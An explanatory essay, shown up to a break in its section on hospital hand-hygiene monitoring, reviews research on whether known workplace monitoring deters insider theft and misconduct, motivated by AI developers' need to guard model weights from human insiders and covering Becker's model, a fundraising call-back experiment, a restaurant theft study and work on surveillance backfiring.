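# The deterrent effect of workplace monitoring on insider misconduct

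## What deterrence by monitoring means

Workplace monitoring means recording or checking what staff do while they work. Employers do it for several reasons, such as measuring output and settling disputes with customers. One of the oldest is the hope that people who know about the monitoring will steal less and break fewer rules. Criminologists, economists and management researchers have studied whether this happens in restaurants, call centres, hospitals and police forces. Companies that build advanced AI systems now have their own reason to care whether monitoring deters misconduct.

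The most valuable thing such a company holds is its AI model's *weights*, the numerical values learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), compares the cost of making weights with the cost of using them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the finished weights would need only the model's architecture, which might be deducible from the weights, and computing power that RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief could also ignore any restrictions the developer places on use.

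Some staff need access to the weights to do their jobs. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them on a few secured servers and record who uses them and how. Research ideas are harder to contain, as RAND pointed out in a follow-up report, because they spread through code, documents and conversation.

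The third of RAND's five security levels is the first at which a company should expect to thwart insiders. It calls for manual and automated monitoring of sensitive interactions with model weights, and for staff to be aware of that monitoring. The records would help an investigator whether or not staff knew of them, so, law and courtesy aside, telling staff makes sense only if the knowledge changes what they do. Nearly all the evidence on whether it does comes from workplaces that never held anything like model weights.

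### The terms

An *insider* is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or data. *Insider misconduct* is theft, unauthorised access or any other breach of policy by an insider, from small violations to espionage. *Known monitoring* is monitoring whose existence the employer has disclosed to the people it covers. *Session recording*, the form most relevant to computer systems, means keeping a record of what a user does during a period of access so that it can be reviewed later. An employer can record everything and review almost none of it.

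Deterrence happens when a person refrains from an offence because they expect to be punished for it. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin calls this general deterrence, as distinct from specific deterrence, which is the effect of being punished on a person's later conduct. General deterrence is more relevant to monitoring, because an employer who catches a thief will often dismiss them and never learn how the punishment affected their later conduct.

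Theorists since the eighteenth century have described the threat of punishment by its certainty, severity and celerity. *Certainty* is the probability that someone detects the offence and punishes it. *Severity* is how much the punished person loses, including job, reputation, money and liberty. *Celerity* is how soon the punishment follows the offence. Nagin notes that celerity has an ambiguous effect even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person can rationally want to get other punishments over with.

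Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities (of arrest, of conviction given arrest, and so on), and the same approach applies to a workplace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system records every session, reviewers look at 10% of sessions, they recognise misconduct in 40% of the offending sessions they look at, and managers punish half of the cases that reach them. The certainty of punishment is then 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 2%. If reviewers looked at 25% of sessions, it would be 5%. More recording equipment would not raise it, because every session is already recorded. A person deciding whether to offend acts on *perceived certainty*, their own estimate of this probability, which may be much higher or lower than 2%.

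Nagin also points out that each stage has its own negative consequences. An arrest may bring censure from friends and family and a loss of standing, whatever a court later decides. An employee whose manager confronts them and then drops the matter still has to face colleagues. So there is no reason to expect equal changes at two stages to deter equally.

*Displacement* occurs when misconduct moves to another place, time, method or channel in response to a control. *Diffusion of benefits* occurs when misconduct also falls where the control does not reach.

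### Four ways monitoring can reduce misconduct

If a company announces session recording on a server and misconduct there then falls by half, deterrence is one of several possible explanations.

The company may have caught and dismissed a few persistent offenders in the first month. This is *incapacitation*, in which misconduct falls because the employer has removed or blocked offenders, without anyone changing their mind. Where a small group commits most of the offences, removal alone can produce a large drop. Or a security team may be watching live and stopping forbidden transfers partway through. Attempts could then be as common as ever while completed thefts become rare. Or the announcement may simply have reminded people of a rule they had forgotten or never taken seriously, in which case a notice on the login screen would have worked just as well without any recording.

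Removal and interruption work even on people who don't know they are being monitored, and arguably work better on them. A reminder works only if staff see it, and deterrence also requires them to believe that punishment will follow. Researchers can rule out removal as the explanation by following the same employees before and after monitoring is announced. To rule out the reminder, they need a comparison group that gets the notice without the monitoring, which few employers would agree to set up.

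Deterrence and incapacitation also differ in timing. Nagin describes incapacitation as a result of failed deterrence, since someone has to offend before anyone can remove them. A shop can accept that when the loss is stock, but it is much harder to accept when someone takes a copy of a file that nobody can retrieve.

### Becker's model

The standard formal account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and other resources in some other way. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives; they face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

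p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence (psychic as well as monetary), f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts income into utility. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. Let G stand for the gain from the offence over the best honest alternative, and L for the loss if punished. The rule is then: offend if G > p × L.

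Take an employee who could gain $10,000 from an offence and would lose $200,000 if punished for it.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Loss if punished (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Gain less expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 4% | $200,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

At 2% the employee comes out ahead on average, at 5% he or she breaks even, and above 5% he or she loses. In general, the break-even probability is G divided by L. The formula assumes that the offender keeps the gain even when caught, which is realistic for information and less so for cash. If the employer could always recover the $10,000, the break-even point would drop only to about 4.8%.

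In the two middle rows, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling the loss, because only the product of the two enters the decision. This version of the model doesn't favour certainty over severity, so any advantage of certainty has to come from how people actually respond to risk, delay and their own guesses about p.

Becker showed that a given percentage increase in p deters more than the same percentage increase in f if the offender likes risk, less if the offender dislikes it, and equally if the offender is indifferent to it. In the middle rows, a 2% chance of losing $400,000 has the same average loss as a 4% chance of losing $200,000, but it is a bigger gamble, so cautious people will find it worse. An employee with $1 million in total wealth and logarithmic utility, a common way of representing aversion to risk, would find the offence still just worth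 committing at a 4% chance of losing $200,000, but not at a 2% chance of losing $400,000.

This conflicts with the usual view among researchers. NSI (2024), a paper on perceptual deterrence, ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Becker accepted the implication that offenders prefer risk at the margin. One could equally conclude that people do not weigh small probabilities and distant losses as the formula assumes.

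Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, call the workplace version of Becker's offender the "rational cheater" and describe two other types of employee. One has a conscience and would find dishonesty so distressing that they never look for an opening. The other has poor impulse control and cares much more about immediate rewards, so the prospect of losing the job next year does little to deter them, though an immediate penalty may deter them considerably. Nagin and colleagues think one economic model could cover all three types, with different parameter values for different people. That seems right, and it means that a single workforce can contain people whom monitoring deters, people who never needed deterring, and people whom a slow disciplinary process will not deter.

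### Three kinds of conduct

"Misconduct" covers acts with very different values of G, p and L, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

A *convenience violation* is a breach that makes work easier, such as copying a file to an unapproved machine because the approved one is slow. The person saves perhaps an hour, so even a modest expected penalty outweighs the benefit. They may not think of the act as an offence, so a reminder could be enough to deter them.

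*Opportunistic theft* exploits access that the person already has and takes little preparation. The typical case is an employee who takes material to a new job. Dismissal is typically an employer's most powerful sanction, as Nagin and colleagues observe, but it is little threat to someone who has already resigned. The remaining parts of L are the risks of a lawsuit, prosecution, or discovery by the new employer.

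*Planned theft* is committed by a *determined insider*, who prepares a serious theft for a large gain, for a cause or under pressure from others. Such a person may try to lower p. Their G may also be larger than L, which makes the theft worthwhile to them even if p is 100%, because they keep the gain after being caught. Someone acting under a threat would also lose something by refusing, which has the same effect as raising G.

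One person can commit more than one of these kinds of act. In *Theft by Employees in Work Organizations* (1983), a study for the National Institute of Justice, John Clark and Richard Hollinger surveyed 9,175 employees of 47 American retailers, hospitals and manufacturers. Employees who admitted to above-average theft were more likely to admit to above-average levels of lesser misconduct, such as sloppy work and abuse of sick leave.

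### Why counts of detected misconduct mislead

Counting cases before and after monitoring begins is an unreliable test of whether it works, because the count itself depends on the monitoring. In Becker's simplest formulation, the number of convictions equals p × O, where p is the probability that an offence leads to conviction and O is the number of offences. Similarly, the number of cases an employer detects equals the probability of detection multiplied by the number of offences.

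Suppose staff commit 100 offences a year and the employer detects 5% of them, or 5 cases. The employer then installs better monitoring and tells staff about it. Offences fall to 50, and the employer now detects 20% of them, or 10 cases. Recorded cases have doubled even though misconduct has halved. A manager who looks only at recorded cases will conclude that the monitoring failed, or that misconduct happened to rise when it was installed. The manager can as easily make the opposite error if offenders move to a channel that nobody watches, because recorded cases then fall while misconduct stays the same.

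Detected cases are also an unrepresentative sample of misconduct. Nagin and colleagues point out that a truly rational cheater will cheat where detection is difficult or expensive, so an employer's files will tend to over-represent careless cheaters.

Researchers have tried several ways round this. Clark and Hollinger surveyed employees anonymously, and about a third admitted to taking company property in the previous year. The survey doesn't depend on detection, but only 54% of the people approached replied, and the result relies on their candour. Another approach is to measure what has gone missing. Retailers track "shrinkage", the gap between the stock they should have and what they do have, but clerical errors and shoplifting also contribute to it. Clark and Hollinger report that most inventory experts privately concede they cannot isolate the employees' share. This approach doesn't work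 for copied data, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

The cleanest solution is to measure misconduct separately from the monitoring that staff experience. Nagin and colleagues studied a telephone fundraising company that paid callers partly by the number of pledges they reported, which gave them a reason to invent some. Head office called back a sample of donors, then told callers and their supervisors which pledges were false. For the experiment, the company raised the true call-back rate from 10% to 25% of pledges and varied the share of bad pledges it reported back to each of its 16 sites. Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew of the change. Staff could therefore see monitoring slacken while the company measured false pledges with a larger sample than before. The method was expensive because each call-back cost as much as the original call. The count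 of bad pledges also still included some from donors who had agreed to give and then changed their minds.

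## The case that known monitoring deters misconduct

Deterrence researchers and economists who study misconduct believe that most workplace theft comes from ordinary staff who take a little when an opportunity comes up, and much less from a few committed thieves. If they are right, an employer should worry less about finding the bad characters and more about every employee's chance of being caught. Someone thinking of inventing a sale or pocketing a cash payment stands to gain a few dollars and could lose their job, so a modest rise in the chance of discovery may be enough to deter them.

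Known monitoring can deter misconduct if enough employees are so nearly undecided about whether to commit it that a change in monitoring would change their choice. This can be true even if most employees don't weigh the gains from misconduct against the risk of being caught.

### The rational cheater

Nagin and colleagues worked out the choice facing their rational cheater, the workplace version of Becker's offender, for a company that pays staff a bonus for results and checks some of the results. In simplified form, an employee will report one more false sale if

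(1 − m) × b > D × J + C

Here m is the share of sales that the company checks and b is the bonus on a sale, so the left side is the employee's expected bonus from a false sale. D is the increase in the probability of dismissal from one more false sale. J is how much more the job is worth to the employee than the best alternative, discounted because the loss would come later. C is the psychological cost of cheating.

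In an invented example, each sale earns a $2 bonus, the company checks 10% of sales, one more false sale raises the chance of dismissal by 0.1 percentage points, and the job is worth $1,500 more than the alternative. A false sale then brings an expected bonus of $1.80 and an expected loss from dismissal of $1.50. An employee who would give up at most 50 cents to avoid lying stays honest, because the 50 cents and the expected loss add up to $2, which is more than the expected bonus. If the company stops checking, the expected bonus rises to $2 and the risk of dismissal disappears, so the same employee cheats. An employee who would give up as much as $3 to avoid lying stays honest in both cases.

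In this example, ending the checks matters because it removes the risk of losing the job, and it hardly changes the gain from cheating. So cheating should rise when monitoring falls, and rise most among people who would lose least if dismissed.

### What callers did when the checks seemed to stop

Nagin and colleagues tested both predictions at a telephone fundraising company. Callers earned a base salary plus a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before the donors' money arrived, which took weeks or months. Its computers could not link an unpaid pledge to the caller who had reported it, so only a call-back could expose an invented pledge.

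When the company hired callers, it told them that head office would call some donors back, but never how many. Each week it deducted the bad pledges it had found from the caller's incentive pay. It rarely penalized callers further, because donors do sometimes change their minds, but a caller with an unusually large number of bad pledges could eventually lose the job. To separate cheating from bad luck, the company counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied having pledged or had only wanted information. It counted donors who had changed their minds separately.

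Over the 60 weeks before the experiment, the company had lowered its call-back rate at all 16 sites from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. In June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at twelve sites and used the savings to call back 25% of pledges at the other four. It gave staff at those four sites the results of only a random subset of the call-backs, so that the rate appeared to be 0%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and it assigned these apparent rates to the sites at random.

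Across all sites there were normally about two suspicious pledges for every hundred that donors confirmed. Compared with 25% checking, there were about three more per hundred after a week with a visible checking rate of zero, so cheating more than doubled. The increase was about 0.6 per hundred at 2%, 1.9 at 5% and 0.2 at 10%. Callers clearly noticed the difference between some checking and none, but they did not track the rate closely, or they would have cheated more at 2% than at 5%.

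Nagin and colleagues also followed 156 callers who had filled in a survey just before the change. The table compares the week before these callers could have noticed it with the week after.

| Site | Visible rate | Callers | Suspicious pledges, week before | Suspicious pledges, week after | Callers whose count rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
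| C | 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| D | 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

Site D had the largest absolute rise. A run of unreliable donors probably doesn't explain it, because the number of donors there who had changed their minds fell from 40 to 27 over the same two weeks. But these numbers are not convincing on their own. Callers at site D were already reporting far more suspicious pledges than callers elsewhere, and the count at site C rose by a larger percentage although nothing visible had changed there.

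The later weeks provide a better test, because the company then raised the visible rate at site D to 10% and cut it to zero at site A. Nagin and colleagues used these randomly assigned rates to predict how many of each caller's suspicious pledges would go unreported, and compared the same caller across weeks. For every suspicious pledge that went unreported, the caller made about 0.7 more the following week. The departure of honest staff cannot explain this increase, because each caller is compared only with themselves.

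Nobody had announced a change, so the speed of the reaction needs explaining. Nagin and colleagues imagine a caller who reports 120 genuine pledges and 4 false ones a week, with 8% of the genuine ones looking suspicious on a call-back. At a 10% checking rate, this caller would have a one in four chance of a week with no reported problems, so one clean week would be weak evidence of a change. But three such callers would all have a clean week only 1.6% of the time, so they could notice a change sooner by sharing their results. Nagin and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people overestimate small risks of a bad outcome but recognise a zero risk accurately. If so, a low rate of checking may deter much more misconduct than the actual chance of being caught would imply, provided staff keep seeing signs of checking.

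The weekly report of bad pledges also reminded callers of the rule. Callers at a site with a visible rate of zero lost both this reminder and the threat of being caught, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Who cheated more and who did not

At site D, 16 of the 39 callers (41%) increased their suspicious pledges. A third of the callers at site C also increased theirs, with no change in monitoring, so the share at site D who were responding to the absence of checks was probably below 41%. Throughout the experiment, the typical caller made almost no suspicious pledges, while callers at the 95th percentile made about 3 to 10 a week.

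Among callers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job, each suspicious pledge they got away with was associated with 1.31 suspicious pledges the following week, compared with 0.73 among callers who expected to find another job easily. This contradicts the prediction that the first group would be more cautious because they had more to lose. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some callers rated their prospects as poor because they knew they had trouble controlling their impulses. A simpler possibility is that the company so rarely dismissed anyone for bad pledges that the value of the job hardly affected callers' decisions.

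Callers' feelings about the employer were a better guide to their behaviour. The survey asked whether the company cared about their well-being, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among callers whose combined score was below the median, each suspicious pledge they got away with was followed by 1.60 in the next week, compared with 0.89 among the rest. If these opinions mattered only because they made the job more valuable, the difficulty of finding another job should have had a similar effect, but it had the opposite one. Nagin and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that people who feel well treated find it more unpleasant to cheat their employer, which in the model means a higher C.

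They collected the opinions before the change in monitoring, so callers did not form them in response to it. But this doesn't show that the opinions affected cheating. A caller who was already inventing pledges may have found it convenient to think badly of the company, and some people may be both harder to please and readier to cheat. If fair treatment does raise C, a company that treats its staff well needs less monitoring to get the same honesty. The model also allows for the possibility that heavy-handed monitoring weakens conscience and increases cheating, which other researchers have tested in experiments.

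### Theft in 392 restaurants

Evidence from one fundraising company gives only weak support for a general claim. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) covers 392 restaurants in 38 American states, belonging to five mid-priced chains with table service. The detailed results come from their 2013 draft of the same title.

All of these restaurants adopted Restaurant Guard, software from the technology company NCR, during the study period of March 2010 to February 2012. It searched sales records for patterns suggesting that a server had kept a customer's payment and altered the bill, and sent the manager a weekly report naming the servers involved. To avoid false accusations, NCR had set it to flag only theft that a server could hardly explain away. Flagged losses averaged $108 per restaurant per week, on weekly sales of about $43,700.

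For Pierce and colleagues, NCR ran the same detection rules on records from before each restaurant adopted the product. The researchers could therefore see earlier thefts that managers never saw. Theft was measured the same way before and after monitoring began, which avoids the main problem with counting detected cases.

The estimate of the software's effect comes from a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change at restaurants that adopted the software with the change at restaurants that had not yet adopted it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the software's effect with everything else that changed, such as the season or the state of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flagged theft falls from $110 to $85 a week at a restaurant that adopts the software, and from $110 to $105 over the same weeks at a restaurant without it. The estimated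 effect is the $25 drop minus the $5 drop, or a reduction of $20 a week.

The estimate is right only if the two restaurants would have followed the same trend without the software. That would be doubtful if managers had bought it in response to a wave of theft. According to NCR, the order of adoption depended on its installation team's schedule, and Pierce and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a restaurant's earlier theft and its adoption date. Because restaurants adopted the software at different times, each could serve as a comparison for others until it adopted the software itself.

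| Outcome, per restaurant per week | Change after adoption | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft | −$24 | −22% |
| Total sales | +$2,975 | about +7% |
| Drink sales | +$927 | +10.5% |
| Tips as a share of card bills | +0.3 percentage points | from an average of 14.8% |

The estimated fall in theft is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly $10 to $37 based on its standard error. The fall was $7 in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, then $29 in the second and $48 in the third. The effect would be expected to grow if staff only gradually realised that managers could now see what they were doing. However, some restaurants had no third month in the data, so part of the growth may reflect a different mix of restaurants.

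Pierce and colleagues also assigned adoption dates to restaurants at random 60 times and repeated the analysis each time. For each outcome, at most one or two of the 60 random sets of dates produced a statistically significant effect, no more than chance would produce. The comparison is weaker late in the period because 77% of the weekly observations come from after adoption, which leaves few restaurants to compare against. The findings held when Pierce and colleagues dropped the last 20 or 30 weeks.

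The drop in theft looks real, but it was partial. Nearly four-fifths of the flagged theft continued, even though it was blatant enough for the software to identify the server responsible.

### Changed behaviour or changed staff

Managers now had a list of thieves and could have dismissed them, in which case theft would have fallen through incapacitation rather than deterrence. Pierce and colleagues therefore estimated the effect twice, once comparing a restaurant's whole staff before and after adoption, and once comparing each server only with his or her own earlier record. If honest newcomers were replacing thieves, the fall would be clearly larger in the first estimate. The two were almost identical, at 5.3 and 5.6 cents per hour worked, so the same people were stealing less.

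Interviews with managers help explain why. A few had dismissed the servers named in the reports, but most were reluctant to do so. Training new staff is expensive, the reports implicated a large share of the existing staff, and an accusation of theft can cause resentment. Most managers seem to have let staff know about the software, either by hinting at it or by announcing it.

After restaurants adopted monitoring, servers with flagged theft in their past left at a rate about 14% higher than before, while the rate for everyone else fell by about 17%. The sizes of these changes depend on how the statistical model treats differences between restaurants. Departures did not jump in the two weeks after a report, as they should have if managers had been dismissing people because of the reports. Pierce and colleagues infer that these servers left by choice, perhaps for restaurants that were easier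 to steal from. Such a departure benefits the employer much as a dismissal would, but it may not benefit the next employer.

In the draft, Pierce and colleagues concluded that misconduct results primarily from management policy, not from individual differences in ethics. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that it is "not solely a function of individual differences in ethics or morality". The published wording fits the evidence better, because people at the fundraising company behaved very differently under the same policy, and most did not cheat more when they could.

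### Why sales rose far more than theft fell

In the restaurant study, sales rose by about 126 times as much as flagged theft fell. Readers might reasonably wonder whether something is wrong with a gap that large.

In the draft, Pierce and colleagues emphasised the explanation that servers made up for lost income. American servers depend on tips, which grow with the size of the bill and the quality of the service. Pierce said in a KCCU interview (2013) that people who can no longer make money by stealing have to make it some other way, and that in a restaurant they can do so by selling more. The higher tip percentage supports this explanation, since customers tend to reward better service.

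But the extra tips would match the lost theft income only if a lot of theft went undetected. At the average tip rate, an extra $2,975 in weekly sales brings in about $440 in tips. If servers were only replacing what they had lost, they must have given up about $440 a week in stolen money at each restaurant, more than 18 times the drop in theft that the software recorded. That is possible, because the software caught only the most obvious cases and managers believed the true losses were much larger.

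A drop in hidden theft could also have raised recorded sales directly. When a server keeps the money for a drink and deletes the drink from the records, the sale goes uncounted. If the server stops, recorded sales rise even though customers are ordering the same things as before. But for this to account for the whole increase, servers would have to have been stealing nearly 7% of sales without detection.

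Other explanations don't depend on hidden theft. In the draft, Pierce and colleagues suggested that managers who no longer had to look for theft could pay more attention to service and food. In the published article, they add that honest staff may work harder when they think the workplace has become fairer, and that staff may believe managers are now watching everything more closely. In that last case, monitoring for theft would also deter slacking in general.

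The restaurants adopted a second NCR product at the same time, a weekly ranking of servers by productivity, which could also have raised sales. Managers said they rarely used it. Pierce and colleagues looked at bartenders, whom the ranking left out, and found that their hourly sales also rose, by $3.31, so the ranking is an unlikely cause of the sales increase. The bartenders' flagged theft fell by 4.6 cents an hour, about as much as in the full sample, but there were far fewer bartenders, so the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

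The sales result is secondary to the question of deterrence. It is good evidence that the software changed how people worked, and it may reflect theft that nobody could measure, but it cannot show how much of that theft there was.

### Security spending in convenience stores

Both studies used a change in monitoring whose timing had little to do with how much staff were stealing. Most employers' data include no such change, which makes the results much harder to interpret. Chen and Sandino (2008), in *Do Internal Controls Mitigate Employee Theft in Chain Organizations?*, compared American convenience stores using survey data for 2003 and 2004. They measured theft by the cash missing from each store, which averaged $3,730 a year, or 0.3% of sales.

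They examined two kinds of monitoring. They measured *formal monitoring*, such as cameras, alarms and guards, by the share of operating expenses that a chain spent on security. They measured *mutual monitoring*, in which co-workers watch each other, by a store's total labour hours, reasoning that more hours usually mean more people working at once.

After Chen and Sandino controlled for wages, staff turnover and local crime, chains that spent more on security did not have less cash missing. An extra 10,000 labour hours a year at a store was associated with a 26% lower shortage, though this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.058). High staff turnover was associated with more missing cash, but this link was weaker in chains that spent more on security, so formal monitoring seemed to help in that respect.

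The main result for formal monitoring, which a critic of deterrence could cite, is weak evidence either way. Chains with a theft problem have a reason to spend more on security, which could hide a real benefit. Chen and Sandino used spending by the whole chain to reduce this bias, but acknowledge that they may not have removed it. Security spending also pays for services such as armoured-car collections, which have little to do with watching staff. Labour hours are no better as a measure of mutual monitoring. Stores with more labour hours are usually busier, and busy stores may differ from quiet ones in many ways that affect how much cash goes missing as a share of sales.

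The turnover result is more useful to the case for deterrence, although it is a correlation from 21 chains. A defender of monitoring would expect it to matter most for employees who are about to leave, who have less to lose by dismissal, and for new employees, whose colleagues don't yet know their habits.

### What staff knew, and what was at stake

Neither of the two stronger studies isolates the effect of telling people about monitoring. All the callers in the experiment knew that call-backs existed. The company varied only how much checking they could infer, so the experiment tests perceived certainty, which is close to the centre of the theory. In the restaurants, nobody recorded what each manager told the staff or when. Some servers may have stopped stealing because they had heard about the software, and others because the manager had taken them aside. A cleaner test would be to install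 the same software in every restaurant and announce it at only half of them. Pierce said in the KCCU interview that the right question about monitoring is what level and type to use and how to communicate it to employees, but his own study provides little evidence on communication.

The studies were also short. The fundraising experiment lasted 14 weeks. In the restaurants, the monthly estimates cover three months, and a weekly analysis of theft extends to 20 weeks after adoption. These periods are long enough to rule out a novelty effect that fades after a week or two, but they don't show what happens after a year in which the reports keep arriving and managers keep dismissing almost nobody.

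The sums were also small. At the fundraising company, a caller with one suspicious pledge a week earned about $41 a month more than a caller with none. Flagged theft in the restaurants averaged 15 cents per hour worked. Monitoring deterred only a minority of the callers and about a fifth of the flagged theft, even though deterrence should work best when there is so little to gain.

The offences were also ones that people repeat. A caller could invent a pledge, wait for the weekly report and then decide whether to invent another. A caller who was caught lost part of a bonus. Callers learned about the monitoring by testing it. Someone who means to steal only once can't learn this way and has to rely on what they already believe about the chance of getting caught.

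## The case that monitoring provokes misconduct

In Nagin and colleagues' model, an employee cheats when the expected bonus exceeds the risk to the job plus C, the psychological cost of cheating. The case for deterrence mostly treats C as a trait that employees bring to the job. Many researchers in organisational behaviour think that monitoring lowers C. In their view, monitoring makes employees somewhat more afraid of punishment but also weakens their conscience, and misconduct rises if the second effect is larger.

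In the invented example of the $2 bonus, checking costs a cheat an average of $1.70, made up of 20 cents in bonuses that the company refuses to pay and $1.50 in risk to the job. Monitoring therefore makes a false sale more tempting only if it lowers C by more than $1.70. If the employee is about to resign, or the company never dismisses anyone for false sales, a drop of just over 20 cents is enough. For misconduct that the checks don't cover, such as taking equipment home, any drop in C increases the temptation. So monitoring should backfire most where staff notice it constantly and managers seldom act on it.

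Monitoring could weaken conscience in several ways. People who know someone is watching may let the watcher decide what is acceptable. They may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate against the employer. Or they may get used to following a rule because someone checks, and stop when the checking ends.

### Staff who feel less responsible

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) propose in *Stripped of agency* that monitoring makes employees feel less responsible for their conduct, which leads them to break more rules. They support this with a survey and an experiment, which they also described for managers in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022).

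The survey covered more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom worked under monitoring. Employees reported their own misconduct, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022). Monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, disregarding instructions, damaging property, stealing office equipment and working slowly on purpose. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel said that the research looked at monitoring in general. The results therefore do not distinguish between a camera above a cash register and software that takes screenshots all day.

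As Thiel and colleagues acknowledge, the survey shows only a correlation. Employers with a rule-breaking problem have more reason to install monitoring, a difficulty that also weakened the convenience-store study. Employers may also monitor most heavily in jobs that people dislike for other reasons. And monitored staff may be more aware of their own violations, since someone who has to log every break knows which ones were unapproved.

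In the experiment, the researchers gave another 200 American employees a set of tasks and warned half of them to expect electronic surveillance while they worked. All the participants then had an opportunity to cheat, and those who expected surveillance were more likely to do so. Because the researchers chose whom to warn, an employer's reasons for monitoring cannot explain the difference. The article for managers does not report how large the difference was.

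Thiel and colleagues also asked participants in both studies who was responsible for their behaviour. Monitored people were more likely than unmonitored people to name the authority figure in charge of the surveillance rather than themselves. The researchers conclude that monitoring reduces people's sense of agency, the feeling that their actions are their own, and that this leads them to act against their own moral standards.

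The evidence that feeling less responsible led people to cheat is weaker than the evidence that surveillance increased cheating. The researchers controlled who expected surveillance but only measured how responsible people felt. People who cheat have a motive to say that somebody else was in charge, so if participants answered the question about responsibility after cheating, some of the reported drop could be an excuse for the cheating and not its cause. A better test would change people's sense of responsibility directly, for example by asking some monitored participants to sign their own work.

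The experiment also varied how fairly participants were treated. The administrator was more respectful to some than to others, and some did not receive the cash reward they had expected. Monitored participants cheated less if they felt fairly treated, which fits Nagin and colleagues' finding that callers with a low opinion of their employer cheated more when they could get away with it. But withholding promised money is a serious breach, so the result is stronger evidence that bad treatment worsens the effects of monitoring than that a decent employer could make monitoring harmless by being kinder. Thiel told BRINK News that monitoring tends to make a workplace feel less just, so it may reduce employees' goodwill when the employer most needs it.

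Of the two studies, only the experiment can support a causal claim, and only about cheating on short tasks. The participants had no job with the researchers to lose, so L in Becker's model was close to zero. The model predicts that a small loss of conscience will outweigh the threat of punishment when L is that low. The survey covered theft from an employer, but it cannot show what caused the theft.

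Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific behaviours, such as theft by restaurant workers. They distinguish these cases, where targeted monitoring leads to an immediate response to one form of misconduct, from the many workplaces where employers have to rely on staff's own sense of right and wrong. Their disagreement with the deterrence researchers is therefore narrower than their article's title suggests.

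### Monitoring as a sign of distrust

Economists have studied resentment of control with a simple game. In the version that Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) tried to replicate in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, one player, the agent, starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to transfer to the other player, the principal. The principal receives two units for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal can control the agent by requiring a minimum transfer.

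As an invented example, suppose an agent would freely give 25 units and the principal would receive double that, 50. Requiring at least 10 units protects the principal from an agent who would have given nothing. But if the requirement offends the first agent, who then gives exactly 10, the principal receives 20 instead of 50.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) found that most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust. An earlier version, *Distrust* (2004), reported that most principals chose not to impose a minimum, and that these principals received more on average.

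However, control sometimes raised the principals' earnings and sometimes lowered them. A minimum makes the least generous agents give more, but agents who are offended by it give less. A stricter minimum can make up for more of the loss from resentment.

Others have had trouble reproducing the result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer subtitled their paper "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) then repeated the low and medium levels of control three times, with 364 students in all. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, and they found mainly small hidden costs.

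They also gave their participants the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated people would be in hypothetical work situations. The answers were similar to those in the original study. Participants said that control would demotivate them, but they reacted much less to it when they were playing for money. The researchers then ran the game with 228 more people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. People may dislike control, but often too weakly to act on it when even a small amount of money is at stake. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask staff how they react to monitoring.

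The game also differs from workplace monitoring. The principal sets a minimum but doesn't watch anyone, and an agent who gives only the minimum breaks no rule. The closest workplace equivalent is an employee who stops doing unpaid extra work after the company introduces timesheets, which may cost the employer a good deal but isn't theft.

### When hospitals stopped monitoring

If monitoring only deters misconduct, behaviour should return to roughly its earlier level when monitoring ends. If monitoring also weakens people's own reasons for following a rule, behaviour should end up worse than it was before monitoring began. The fundraising experiment could not distinguish these possibilities because callers had always worked under some checking, so there was no earlier unmonitored period for comparison.

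In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied hand hygiene in hospitals, where staff in many settings follow the guidelines less than half the time. The hospitals used radio tags to record whether individual caregivers cleaned their hands. According to Staats, the system covered 71 hospital units. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals over more than three years.

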